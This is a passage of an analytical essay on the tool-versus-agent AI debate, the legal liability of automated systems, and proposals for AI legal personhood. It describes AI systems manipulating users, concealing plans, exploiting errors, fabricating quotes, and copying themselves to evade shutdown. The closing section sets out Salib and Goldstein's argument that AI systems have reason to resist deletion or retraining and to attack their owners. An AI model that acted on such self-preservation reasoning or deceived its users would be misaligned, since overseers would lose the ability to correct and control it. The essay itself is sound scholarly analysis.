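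To show where this could lead, Yudkowsky adapted an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers, truthfully and with 99.999% reliability, that the patient will inevitably die of it soon. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

The example does not work against Karnofsky's code as he wrote it. That code scores the actions open to the patient, so if it rated suicide highly, it would display "suicide" as its recommendation, and the patient would see that it had answered the wrong question. The program becomes dangerous only if it scores its own messages by their effects, because it would then choose messages for the reactions they produce, and the patient's reaction would no longer be a check on the plan. So Yudkowsky showed that a program that only displays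 its recommendations can still be unsafe, and he gave a plausible reason why designers might drift into building the dangerous version, but he did not show that they must.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's evidence about existing software. Computers reallocate memory without asking, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move by themselves, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People notice programs that make suggestions because those programs are visible to them, but for most code, getting human advice takes too much time or effort or adds too little. This is a strong objection to the claim that nearly all software only displays information, but not to the claim that nearly all software lacks goals of its own, since a program can adjust a fuel mix without having goals.

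In the comments, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued over whether past software was any guide to AGI. Yudkowsky cited the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its outputs would be much harder to explain than those of Google Maps. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why it made its recommendations, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

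### Why tools might turn into agents

Tallinn had raised a simpler objection in 2011. Anyone who owned Karnofsky's machine could add a trivial program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried out each answer. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, but he didn't expect people to do it while it was unsafe.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2014, in *Tools want to become agents*, that the machine might recommend its own change from tool to agent. A good plan makes the best use of its owner's resources, which include the AI, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to let the AI pursue it. Suppose that the airport driver's car can steer itself, and that the list of options includes letting the program drive. It might cover the ring road in 36 minutes, because it can react to a traffic jam before a person would have read the screen. That option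 scores 64, the highest on the list, so the program, while still only displaying advice, recommends that the driver let it take over the driving.

Despite its title, this argument doesn't require the program to want anything, which makes it hard to dismiss. Armstrong added that the AI might conceal this part of its plan, depending on what preferences its programmers had given it, but Karnofsky's tool has no such preferences. One reader objected that a tool asked to find a plan and stop would simply stop, as Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. It would stop, but the plan it found could still be one that makes it an agent. Even the argument's defenders in that discussion were unsure how far a toy example like this applies to real systems.

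In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen argued that agents would earn more and be more intelligent than tools. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a program takes 30 minutes to do a job and a person takes another 30 to approve the result. The job will always take at least half an hour, however fast the program gets. If the program's share falls to three minutes, the person accounts for 91% of the remaining time, so each improvement to the program increases the temptation to remove the person.

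Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, shows how the human role can shrink. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, human players picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

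The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. A program that has to locate a cut-off point on a scale to within one part in a thousand needs roughly a thousand random examples, but only about ten if it picks each one itself, because it can halve the remaining range every time. This is why Karnofsky's assumption of fixed data matters. He had said that a tool could recommend collecting more data and let people decide, but a learner that has to wait for permission each time loses much of the advantage.

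Gwern's best-known example is the Go program AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. Its developers then had it play against itself, which raised it from professional level to better than any human and exposed it to positions that never occurred in the human games.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent that has learned when to hold back will do at least as well as any tool, since it can always decline to act and just report. But the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn this, and it compares performance, not safety. Another weakness is that many of the essay's "actions" take place inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine more closely, and a system that does all of this could still just display its answer. Even AlphaGo, which learned by acting, can be used to suggest moves to a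 human player.

The economic argument is a better reason than the argument about learning to expect systems that act in the world. The argument about learning is mainly a reason to expect training that involves action. Such training is a problem for Karnofsky even if the finished product only displays text, because a program that learns by acting for reward can pick up a goal that nobody chose, as happened in the CoinRun experiments.

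### A price for staying with tools

For the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated how much more an economy with AI agents might produce. In the report's "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In its "Agent World", AI systems can also replace workers and multiply. The model calculates output from capital (*K*), the level of technology (*A*) and the number of human workers (*L*):

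- Tool World: output = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65
- Agent World: output = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^0.65

Here *N* is the number of AI agents and *ω* is the number of human workers each agent equals. If there were as many agents as workers and each did one person's work, output would be multiplied by 2^0.65, a rise of about 57%, even without new technology. Agents also work as researchers in the model, so technology improves faster.

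Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045 with different values for the uncertain quantities. Average growth was 2.0% a year with tools and 5.8% with agents, compared with 1.8% without either. By 2045 the agent economy was on average 3.55 times as large as the tool economy. The tool economy was larger in only about 2% of the runs.

A few runs with very high growth pull up the average. The median growth rate with agents was 4.6%, which over twenty years would make the agent economy only about 1.7 times as large as the tool economy. The model also assumes that the safety problems are solved, that agents can substitute perfectly for people, and that the transition causes no unemployment or unrest. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound and says it is unsurprising that agents produce more growth, because the size of the human population limits Tool World by definition.

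Tool World also differs from the world Karnofsky had in mind. Its tools are narrow and raise a researcher's output by between 10% and 90%, while Karnofsky's tool would be a general intelligence that could tell its owner how to cure every disease. People would still have to carry out the plans, but the gap between Tool World and the world it is compared with probably overstates what humanity would lose by choosing his design.

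Sytsma also estimates that giving up the agents would be justified only if Tool World offered other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025, depending on how risk-averse the decision-maker is. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest because the danger could be human extinction. But in the median run, enabling agents to start multiplying a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, which is a strong incentive to hurry.

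The report mixes two kinds of claim when it introduces the debate. It cites the physicist Max Tegmark on the value of controllable tools, then says that "conversely" Gwern argues that agents perform better. These views do not conflict, because Tegmark's is a claim about design and Gwern's is a forecast about performance. Someone could believe that agents will outperform tools and still think that people should not build agents.

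### The forecast against events

Karnofsky revised his view in 2016. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that reinforcement learning might make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had also guessed that people would generally be able to see how an algorithm reached its answer, but deep learning seemed to make that extremely hard. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

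Developments over the next few years fit Karnofsky's original forecast better. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learned to predict the next piece of a text, and people used them by typing something and reading the output. The models could do an unusually wide range of things and took no action in the world. In 2023 a forum thread, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, compared the two camps' predictions with what had happened. One participant thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because the systems were more general than the tool camp had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic". That participant had expected such capable systems to need agency.

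This is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that broad ability does not require a system that acts, but weaker evidence for the rest of his view. A language model has no list of options with visible scores, so users could not see its reasoning, which was supposed to make tools safe. And because people with goals wrote much of the text it learned from, a good predictor can imitate them. Gwern thought the danger of agents emerging inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to be good at playing the role of people with goals.

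Another participant in the thread already thought that the world was heading towards agents by default, and said this view would prove very wrong if the leading systems of 2028 were still "basically autocomplete" and could not take long series of actions without people, unless this was because people had agreed to hold back. Developers settled the question before then by training their text predictors to use computers and carry out whole tasks, and selling the results as agents.

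Customers bought AI agents in large numbers. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), OpenAI's programming agent Codex had 20 million weekly users by August 2026. Annualised revenue from Anthropic's rival product, Claude Code, rose from about $2.5 billion in February to over $14 billion in June. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. By the end of October, Anthropic's alone had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which cited a regulatory filing. These totals include much more than agents, so the product figures are better evidence of demand for agents. Karnofsky himself has joined Anthropic, according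 to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025).

Karnofsky's default held for a few years and then failed, for reasons that Tallinn and Gwern had given. Tallinn had predicted that groups with rival machines would want to cut the time their machines spend waiting for people. Karnofsky had thought this hardly mattered, because he expected whoever switched on the first such machine to win outright. Instead, several companies have comparable models and compete for the same customers. He also expected people to hold back until they were very confident of safety, which looks wrong given that OpenAI has kept selling agents through a series of incidents in 2026.

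This is strong evidence about incentives, but it doesn't settle whether the systems have goals of their own. The sales figures show that people want software that carries out tasks. An agent that does exactly what its user asked, by the steps the user would have chosen, meets Karnofsky's definition of an agent without showing any goal that a person didn't supply. The move to agents does make the question more pressing, because a system that acts can do damage before anyone has read its output.

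A law that treated AI as property would not refute any of these arguments. Letting the program drive scores 64 and the ring road scores 62 regardless of who owns the program, and AlphaGo would have learned as much from playing itself if nobody had owned it. The law could still weaken the economic argument if it made owners pay for the damage their agents cause. Owners would then have a reason to keep a person in the loop wherever they expected the damage to cost more than the delay.

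## How contract and liability law treats automated systems as tools

Contract and liability law often holds people responsible for what their automated systems do, which is a large part of the normative claim. Some of the lawmakers and judges who made these rules defended them with the descriptive claim that a program only does what its makers told it to do, so those rules may need a new justification if that stops being true. Others gave reasons that would also apply to a program with goals of its own.

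### A tool without volition

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model statute for US states approved in 1999 by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, removes legal obstacles to electronic contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts actions or responds to messages without a person reviewing them. Two electronic agents can make a binding contract even if nobody knew about it at the time.

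In an official comment, the drafters called an electronic agent a tool of the person who employs it, and wrote that this person is generally responsible for the results "since the tool has no independent volition of its own". They inferred a normative claim, that the user is responsible, from a descriptive one, that the program has no volition. They then conceded that an electronic agent can by definition start and answer transactions, within its programming, "without further attention of that party". The two statements are compatible, since a thermostat also works unattended and has no volition. But because the agent can act unattended, the user's responsibility can't depend on directing each action.

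The rule probably doesn't need the point about volition. Another comment lists three purchase orders that all count as a person's own act. In the first, the person types their name on an emailed order. In the second, an authorised employee types it for them. In the third, the person's computer sends the order when stock data fall within certain limits, much as the grocery's fixed-rule program does. The employee has volition, yet the order still binds the employer. At most, the computer's lack of volition explains why it doesn't need authority to place the order and the employee does.

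The drafters assumed that programs could act only within preset instructions, but thought that artificial intelligence might, within the act's useful life, give programs "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The drafters did not explain what this would mean, but the natural reading is that the definition would cover the new programs and their users would still be bound. A comment on automated contracts gives a better reason for binding users, because it finds the intention to make a contract in the programming *and use* of the machine. A shop that switches on a target-seeking program intends to buy what the program orders, even if nobody at the shop had that product in mind.

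A customer who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program can cancel if the program gave no chance to correct it and the customer acts promptly, so companies have a reason to add a confirmation screen. If the program itself makes the error, the act usually leaves the matter to the older law of mistake. That law often depends on what the other party knew, which is hard to establish when the other party was also a program.

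### Ether at 250 times the market price

Courts in Singapore faced this problem after a night of strange cryptocurrency trades. Quoine ran an exchange on which B2C2, an English company, traded through its own program. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update them in the program that placed Quoine's orders. By Quoine's estimate, that program did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, which means keeping offers to buy and sell constantly available. The program stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin, and the existing offers ran out over the next six days.

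On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other traders' offers, but its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were none. In the 13 trades that followed, the exchange charged the two customers about 3,092.5 bitcoin, more than they had, for 309.25 ether. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, they would have paid about 12.4 bitcoin (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020).

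Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which makes a contract void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Both versions of the defence depend on B2C2's state of mind, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

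The trial judge therefore relied on what the programmer knew and intended when writing the relevant code. In a passage quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?*, the judge wrote that the programs "have no mind of their own" and compared them to a blender that saves a cook some work. Robotics Law Journal (2020) reports that the appeal judges agreed by a majority of four to one. They added that knowledge gained later also counts, up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise somebody could notice that a program was making money from other people's mistakes, leave it running and claim not to have known.

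The case came to depend on why Boonen had chosen 10 bitcoin. He had started with a very high number, then reduced it to 50 and later to 10. He mainly wanted the program to keep working when the market was empty, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely. The trial judge, in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *2019 SGHCI 3* (2019), called this the most troubling aspect of the case but concluded that Boonen had been opportunistic, not sinister. The appeal majority thought he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the customers' mistake. Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2.

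The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. They thought this alone might defeat the main version of the defence. Later courts may therefore give their discussion of the programmer's mind less weight than its fame suggests.

### What "deterministic" leaves out

Only part of the reasoning in *Quoine* relies on the descriptive claim. The Court of Appeal held that the trades were contracts because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and to accept what the programs did, at least within their programmed limits. People can make the same choice about a program that learns. But the majority also examined the programmer's state of mind, and said it did so because B2C2's program was deterministic.

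They defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input. They then put it "another way", saying that such a program does just what its programmer told it to do and cannot develop its own responses. But a program can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Engineers can run a trained neural network without random choices, so that it always gives the same output for the same input, even though no programmer wrote its responses or knew what they would be. The grocery's target-seeking program could be deterministic in this way, ordering four hundred cases of coffee every time it received the same stock levels and prices.

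The judges' method depends on the second property. Boonen's fallback price was evidence of what he knew because he had picked it. Suppose B2C2 had instead trained its program in simulated markets, rewarding it for profit, and the program had learned to quote absurd prices whenever other offers disappeared, because automated buyers sometimes accepted them. Nobody at B2C2 would have picked the price or wondered who would pay it. A court that examined what the programmers knew would find no knowledge of any mistake, and B2C2 could keep the bitcoin even though its program had learned to exploit other people's errors. Companies could avoid much of the law of mistake by training their programs instead of writing them.

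The majority's rule would deal with some of these cases, because it includes what the people running the program learn before the contract, but it would not help if nobody was watching. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, proposed asking what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades as they happened. This test would work equally well for a trained program, since it doesn't depend on how the program arrived at its price. The majority had rejected a similar test from Quoine, which imagined the traders meeting in person just before the deal. They found it artificial because the traders had agreed to do without any such last look.

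The trial judgment raises a third possibility. SCL reports that the judge quoted a British judge, Lord Briggs, who expected that courts would one day identify a robot's governing mind as they do a corporation's. A court could then treat what the program had learned about its victims as the company's own knowledge. That would abandon the descriptive claim that the program is a tool but keep the normative one, since the company would still have to give the money back.

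### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested passengers could apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's employees later said this was not allowed, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt.

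The case is famous for the argument that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for itself, which was the tribunal's reading of what the airline had argued. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the tribunal as reporting that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal added that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called the submission remarkable. Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have excused it if a human employee had given the same bad advice, so it had little to do with AI.

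The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. That reason applies equally to a page of fixed text and a chatbot with its own goals. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that an employee represented the airline, and that apparently nobody gave evidence about what sort of chatbot it was or who had programmed it. *Moffatt* is therefore a clear example of a tribunal applying the normative claim without relying on the descriptive one. Because nobody made a serious argument that the chatbot had acted autonomously, the case is poor evidence of how courts would treat such an argument about an AI system.

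### Refusing the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses that argument directly. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, and says she wanted a guardrail that would hold up as the technology evolves.

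The statute defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and produces outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives", so it does not rest on a claim that AI lacks autonomy. The definition easily covers systems that find their own ways to reach a target. Some other states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

A ban on the defence that an AI system acted autonomously changes the result of a case only when the system really did something nobody told it to do. If AI systems never acted autonomously, defendants who claimed they had would lose on the facts, and the ban would only save some time in court.

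There is also a good reason for the law to rule out autonomy as a defence. Suppose two companies offer the same medical chatbot. One has nurses check the riskier answers, while the other lets the chatbot answer alone. The second company could use the defence more easily because it had supervised its product less. The defence would therefore reward companies for giving their systems more freedom, and injured patients would be left with a claim against a chatbot that has no assets to compensate them. This would do more harm as AI systems become more autonomous.

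The law firm Baker Botts justifies the statute differently, starting from a 1979 remark by IBM that computers cannot be accountable. The firm argues that if computers make decisions anyway, accountability passes to those who built, modified or deployed them. This argument depends on the premise that somebody must always be accountable, not on whether the computer has goals. The premise is not true of all losses, since nobody is accountable for damage caused by lightning.

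AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new liability. Injured people must still prove their case, often under the older rule that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The company with the unsupervised chatbot cannot argue that the chatbot acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer, and it might call the same engineers to testify.

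### The model law's separate questions

The UNCITRAL model law has a similar rule for contracts. Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule does not escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system. Like AB 316, this rule applies whether or not the system has goals.

The central rule attributes an action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide lists facts that may help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action, but the list does not include the program's will. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" in case these implied that a system has an independent will, but a court could apply the rule in the same way if they had used both words.

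Attribution only connects an action to a person instead of to the machine, and other law decides what that person owes. In *Quoine*, for example, attribution would identify B2C2 as the seller of the ether, but would not decide whether the sale could stand. The drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind, under which a party's knowledge could be inferred from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party started using it. They left it out because legal requirements vary so much, so judges will have to work out how to apply those requirements to systems that learn.

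The optional article on unexpected actions would let the grocery refuse the coffee if the supplier should have realised that the grocery did not expect it. This partly avoids the difficulty, because the test is what the two parties could have expected rather than what a programmer was thinking. Businesses can also settle these matters between themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has yet to approve.

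### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

All these rules face the objection that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control. Boonen designed almost all of his program himself, and the judges still thought he could not have predicted the trades. A company that trains a model can predict less about what it will do, and a shop that rents the model can predict even less. The objection also applies to deterrence, because making people pay changes their behaviour only if they could have acted differently. It is hard to see what the shop should have done about an order it could not have expected.

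In an ordinary negligence case, the objection can decide who wins. Defendants are generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen and guarded against. A Californian court could therefore reject the autonomy defence and still rule against someone injured by an AI system, because the system's behaviour was too hard to foresee. The victim would then bear the loss, despite also being unable to foresee or control that behaviour.

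The usual reply is strict liability, under which people pay for certain harms even if they took every reasonable precaution. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired competent contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but the judges made him pay because they reasoned that someone who collects something dangerous on their land, for their own purposes, must bear the risk of its escape. The ruling assigned him the loss without blaming him, since somebody had to bear it and the neighbour had neither built the reservoir nor gained from it.

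Strict liability can also deter harm even when nobody could have predicted the particular accident. Suppose the grocery's target-seeking program earns €20,000 a year more than the fixed-rule version, but also causes other people losses that nobody can predict individually. If the shop pays only for foreseeable harm, it gains €20,000 whether those losses average €5,000 or €30,000 a year, so it will use the program in both cases. If it has to pay for all the harm, it gains €15,000 in the first case and loses €10,000 in the second, so it will go back to the fixed-rule version when the losses exceed the extra earnings. The shop only needs to know roughly how much damage such programs do in a year to make that choice.

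In 1993 the House of Lords held that the rule in *Rylands* covers only kinds of damage that the defendant could have foreseen. That limit seems sensible for AI too. The shop could not have predicted an order for four hundred cases of coffee, but it could have predicted that a program free to choose its own orders would sometimes buy the wrong thing. The objection that the owner could not have foreseen the harm is much stronger when the kind of harm is new, for example if the ordering program broke into a supplier's computers to get a better price. After the first few widely reported cases, other owners could no longer call that kind of harm unforeseeable.

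The reply has other weaknesses. For a system without a track record, nobody knows the average loss. An owner with only €50,000 can lose no more in a €5 million accident than in a €50,000 one, which is a reason to require insurance, as most countries do for cars. It is also unclear who should pay, since the shop decides whether to use the program but only the developer can retrain it. AB 316 takes the same defence away from developers, modifiers and users but does not divide the loss among them, and the model law leaves any claim a user has against the provider to other law.

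Neither of these laws imposes strict liability, so legislators and courts would have to adopt it separately. If they do, they will need a different reason from the one in the 1999 comment, which was that people are responsible for their tools because tools have no volition. Strict liability applies to reservoirs and tigers because their keepers cannot fully control them, and that reason becomes stronger as AI systems become less like tools. But it still assumes that the owner can decide whether to keep running the system. If a program copied itself to other computers and kept running after the shop switched it off, the shop could compensate the victims until its money ran out, but making it pay would not stop the program.

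## Proposals for AI legal personhood, 2017 to 2026

Making owners pay for a program's mistakes works only if they have enough money and can still stop the program. Some lawmakers and scholars have suggested that the program itself should pay, which would require it to be a legal person. Legislators have given that status to companies and a river, so they could also give it to software. Supporters and opponents of doing so have often based their arguments about what the law should be on what AI can do.

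### From "simple tools" to "electronic persons"

In its February 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a directive on robots. In the preamble, Parliament reasoned that robots can learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions", and that as they become more autonomous, they are less like "simple tools in the hands of other actors", such as the manufacturer or the owner. It therefore doubted that ordinary liability rules were sufficient, and raised the possibility of a new legal category for robots. Later in the resolution, it asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause.

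The European Parliament's 2017 resolution starts from a descriptive claim, that autonomous robots are not simple tools. It defines autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without outside control, and calls this purely technological, so it doesn't claim that robots have minds. Its conclusion that a robot might answer for its own acts is normative. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs an unstated premise, that the law can hold people responsible only for acts they directed or could have foreseen. If that were true, nobody would be responsible for a fully autonomous act, and making the robot an electronic person would at least give the law someone to hold responsible.

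But the premise is false, since owners are liable for harm done by their dogs, and the mill owner in *Rylands* was liable for damage from his reservoir. Parliament noted that manufacturers, owners and users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. It also claimed that the traditional rules could not identify who should compensate the victim of an autonomous decision. A robot's autonomy can make it hard to tell who caused a decision, but not who owns the robot. Parliament itself suggested a register naming everyone who had paid into a robot's compensation fund.

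Another paragraph of the resolution, however, says that the more a robot can learn and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be, and that for now a human must be responsible. On this view, a robot's autonomy is a reason to move liability from one person to another, such as from the user to the trainer, and the robot itself need not be liable.

Parliament listed electronic persons last of six options, and only for "the long run". The others included compulsory insurance, compensation funds, and limited liability for makers and owners who paid into a fund. Parliament's detailed recommendations on civil liability included insurance and a fund but no electronic persons. A robot starts with no money, so people would have to pay into its fund whether or not it was a legal person. For a victim, the main difference is whether they can sue anyone else when the fund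 runs out.

### The open letter of 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). Reported counts of signatories range from 156 to 220. The signatories included roboticists, lawyers, doctors and ethicists, who had rather different objections.

Some of the objections were to Parliament's description of how robots behave. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reports that the signatories accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) adds that they thought science fiction and sensational news had led Parliament to overestimate robots' capabilities.

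The signatories also raised objections that did not depend on how robots behaved. They argued that neither existing model of legal personhood would fit. If the law modelled robots on human beings, robots would acquire human rights, and Euronews (2018) reports a warning that this could itself breach human rights. If the law modelled them on companies, each robot would need human beings to represent and direct it, according to UP' Magazine.

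The objections about capabilities were reasonable in 2018 but are weaker now. Someone who opposed electronic persons only because robots could not surprise their makers would have to reconsider after a model running a simulated vending business invented competitors' quotes to use against its suppliers. These objections also do not challenge Parliament's bridging premise. If the best reply to a proposal for electronic persons is that robots are still tools, then robots that stopped being tools would seem to deserve the status.

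The objection about human rights applies only to a status modelled on human beings, and a duty to pay damages doesn't require such a status. The comparison with companies is more useful. A company acts through its directors, and even the Whanganui River has human guardians who speak for it. A statute could likewise require an electronic person to have human directors, so the comparison doesn't rule out such a person. But some recent proposals would leave the humans out. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026) reports that the Argentine president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026.

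### Hiding behind an electronic person

Joanna Bryson, whose wider case for treating robots as property also rests on human responsibility, examined the proposal with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that the law could make a machine a legal person, since legal personhood is a fiction that legislators can extend to almost anything, but argue that doing so would be "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They worry mainly that people would use electronic persons as liability shields, keeping the profits and leaving the machine to take the blame. A victim could sue the machine, but it might have nothing to pay with, and a court would have no obvious way to punish it.

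Suppose the grocery registers its ordering program as an electronic person and gives it €5,000. The program orders four hundred cases of coffee at €100 each and cannot pay. If the debt belongs to the program alone, the supplier recovers €5,000 and loses €35,000, even though the shop keeps the profit in a good month.

Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, a separate legal person that a group of governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and the English courts ruled that its creditors could not recover its debts from the governments.

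Companies already limit their owners' liability in this way, but Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank gives two reasons to treat AI entities differently, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can make rules on how much capital each must hold ineffective by dividing a business among many of them, each with very little money. Many of them also run on the same underlying model, so one defect can make them all cause harm at once. Insurers and compensation funds rely on accidents happening at different times, and a fund like the one Parliament suggested might have to pay every claim in the same week.

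Legal personhood shields an AI system's owner from liability best when the system is a tool in the descriptive sense. A program with no goals of its own will do whatever its owner wants, while its debts stay in its own name. One that has its own goals would be less useful to the owner, since it might keep the money.

Parliament changed its mind in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI. It still thought the opacity and autonomy of AI systems could make it impossible to trace a harmful act to a particular human decision, but it now said legal personality was unnecessary because the law could hold responsible whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk. It proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems. Parliament no longer assumed that people can be held responsible only for simple tools, though it still didn't consider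 robots to be simple tools.

### A game between people and machines

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein first circulated a very different argument for AI rights in 2024. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers future systems that could replace human workers across much of the economy, carry out long plans and pursue goals that people do not want. Salib and Goldstein reject the descriptive claim that these systems are tools and deny that the law ought to treat them as property. They argue that giving the systems rights would make people safer, not that the systems deserve rights, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

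Under current law, the company that builds a system owns it and may delete or retrain it. The company would rather replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. If the system can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent its replacement, and since the police and the government would take the company's side, it has a reason to disable them too. On this account, treating a goal-directed system as a tool makes it behave less like a tool, because it gives the system reasons to resist its owner's control.

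Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game with two players, AI and humans. "Attack" means trying to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals, so a human attack includes shutting the system down or retraining it. Each box below lists the AI's payoff first.

| Current law | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

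Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Against a peaceful opponent, an attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against another attacker it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion.

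One remedy would be to give AI systems a right not to be deleted, while still letting their owners make them work. In the model, when the humans exploit the AI and it obeys, this right moves 1,500 from the humans' payoff to the AI's.

| Protection from deletion only | Humans exploit | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

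Humans now do best by exploiting an obedient AI, and the AI does best by obeying, so there is no war. But this peace is fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 or it will rebel, and the humans must get more than 3,000 or they would do better to leave it alone. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to share. If an unanswered attack in the original game is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both sides. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will keep a promise that costs them money, especially if they expect it to become more powerful later.

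Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that an agreement between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be useless, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. In their model, an exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading for as long as neither attacks.

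| Contract rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | 3 / 3 for every exchange |

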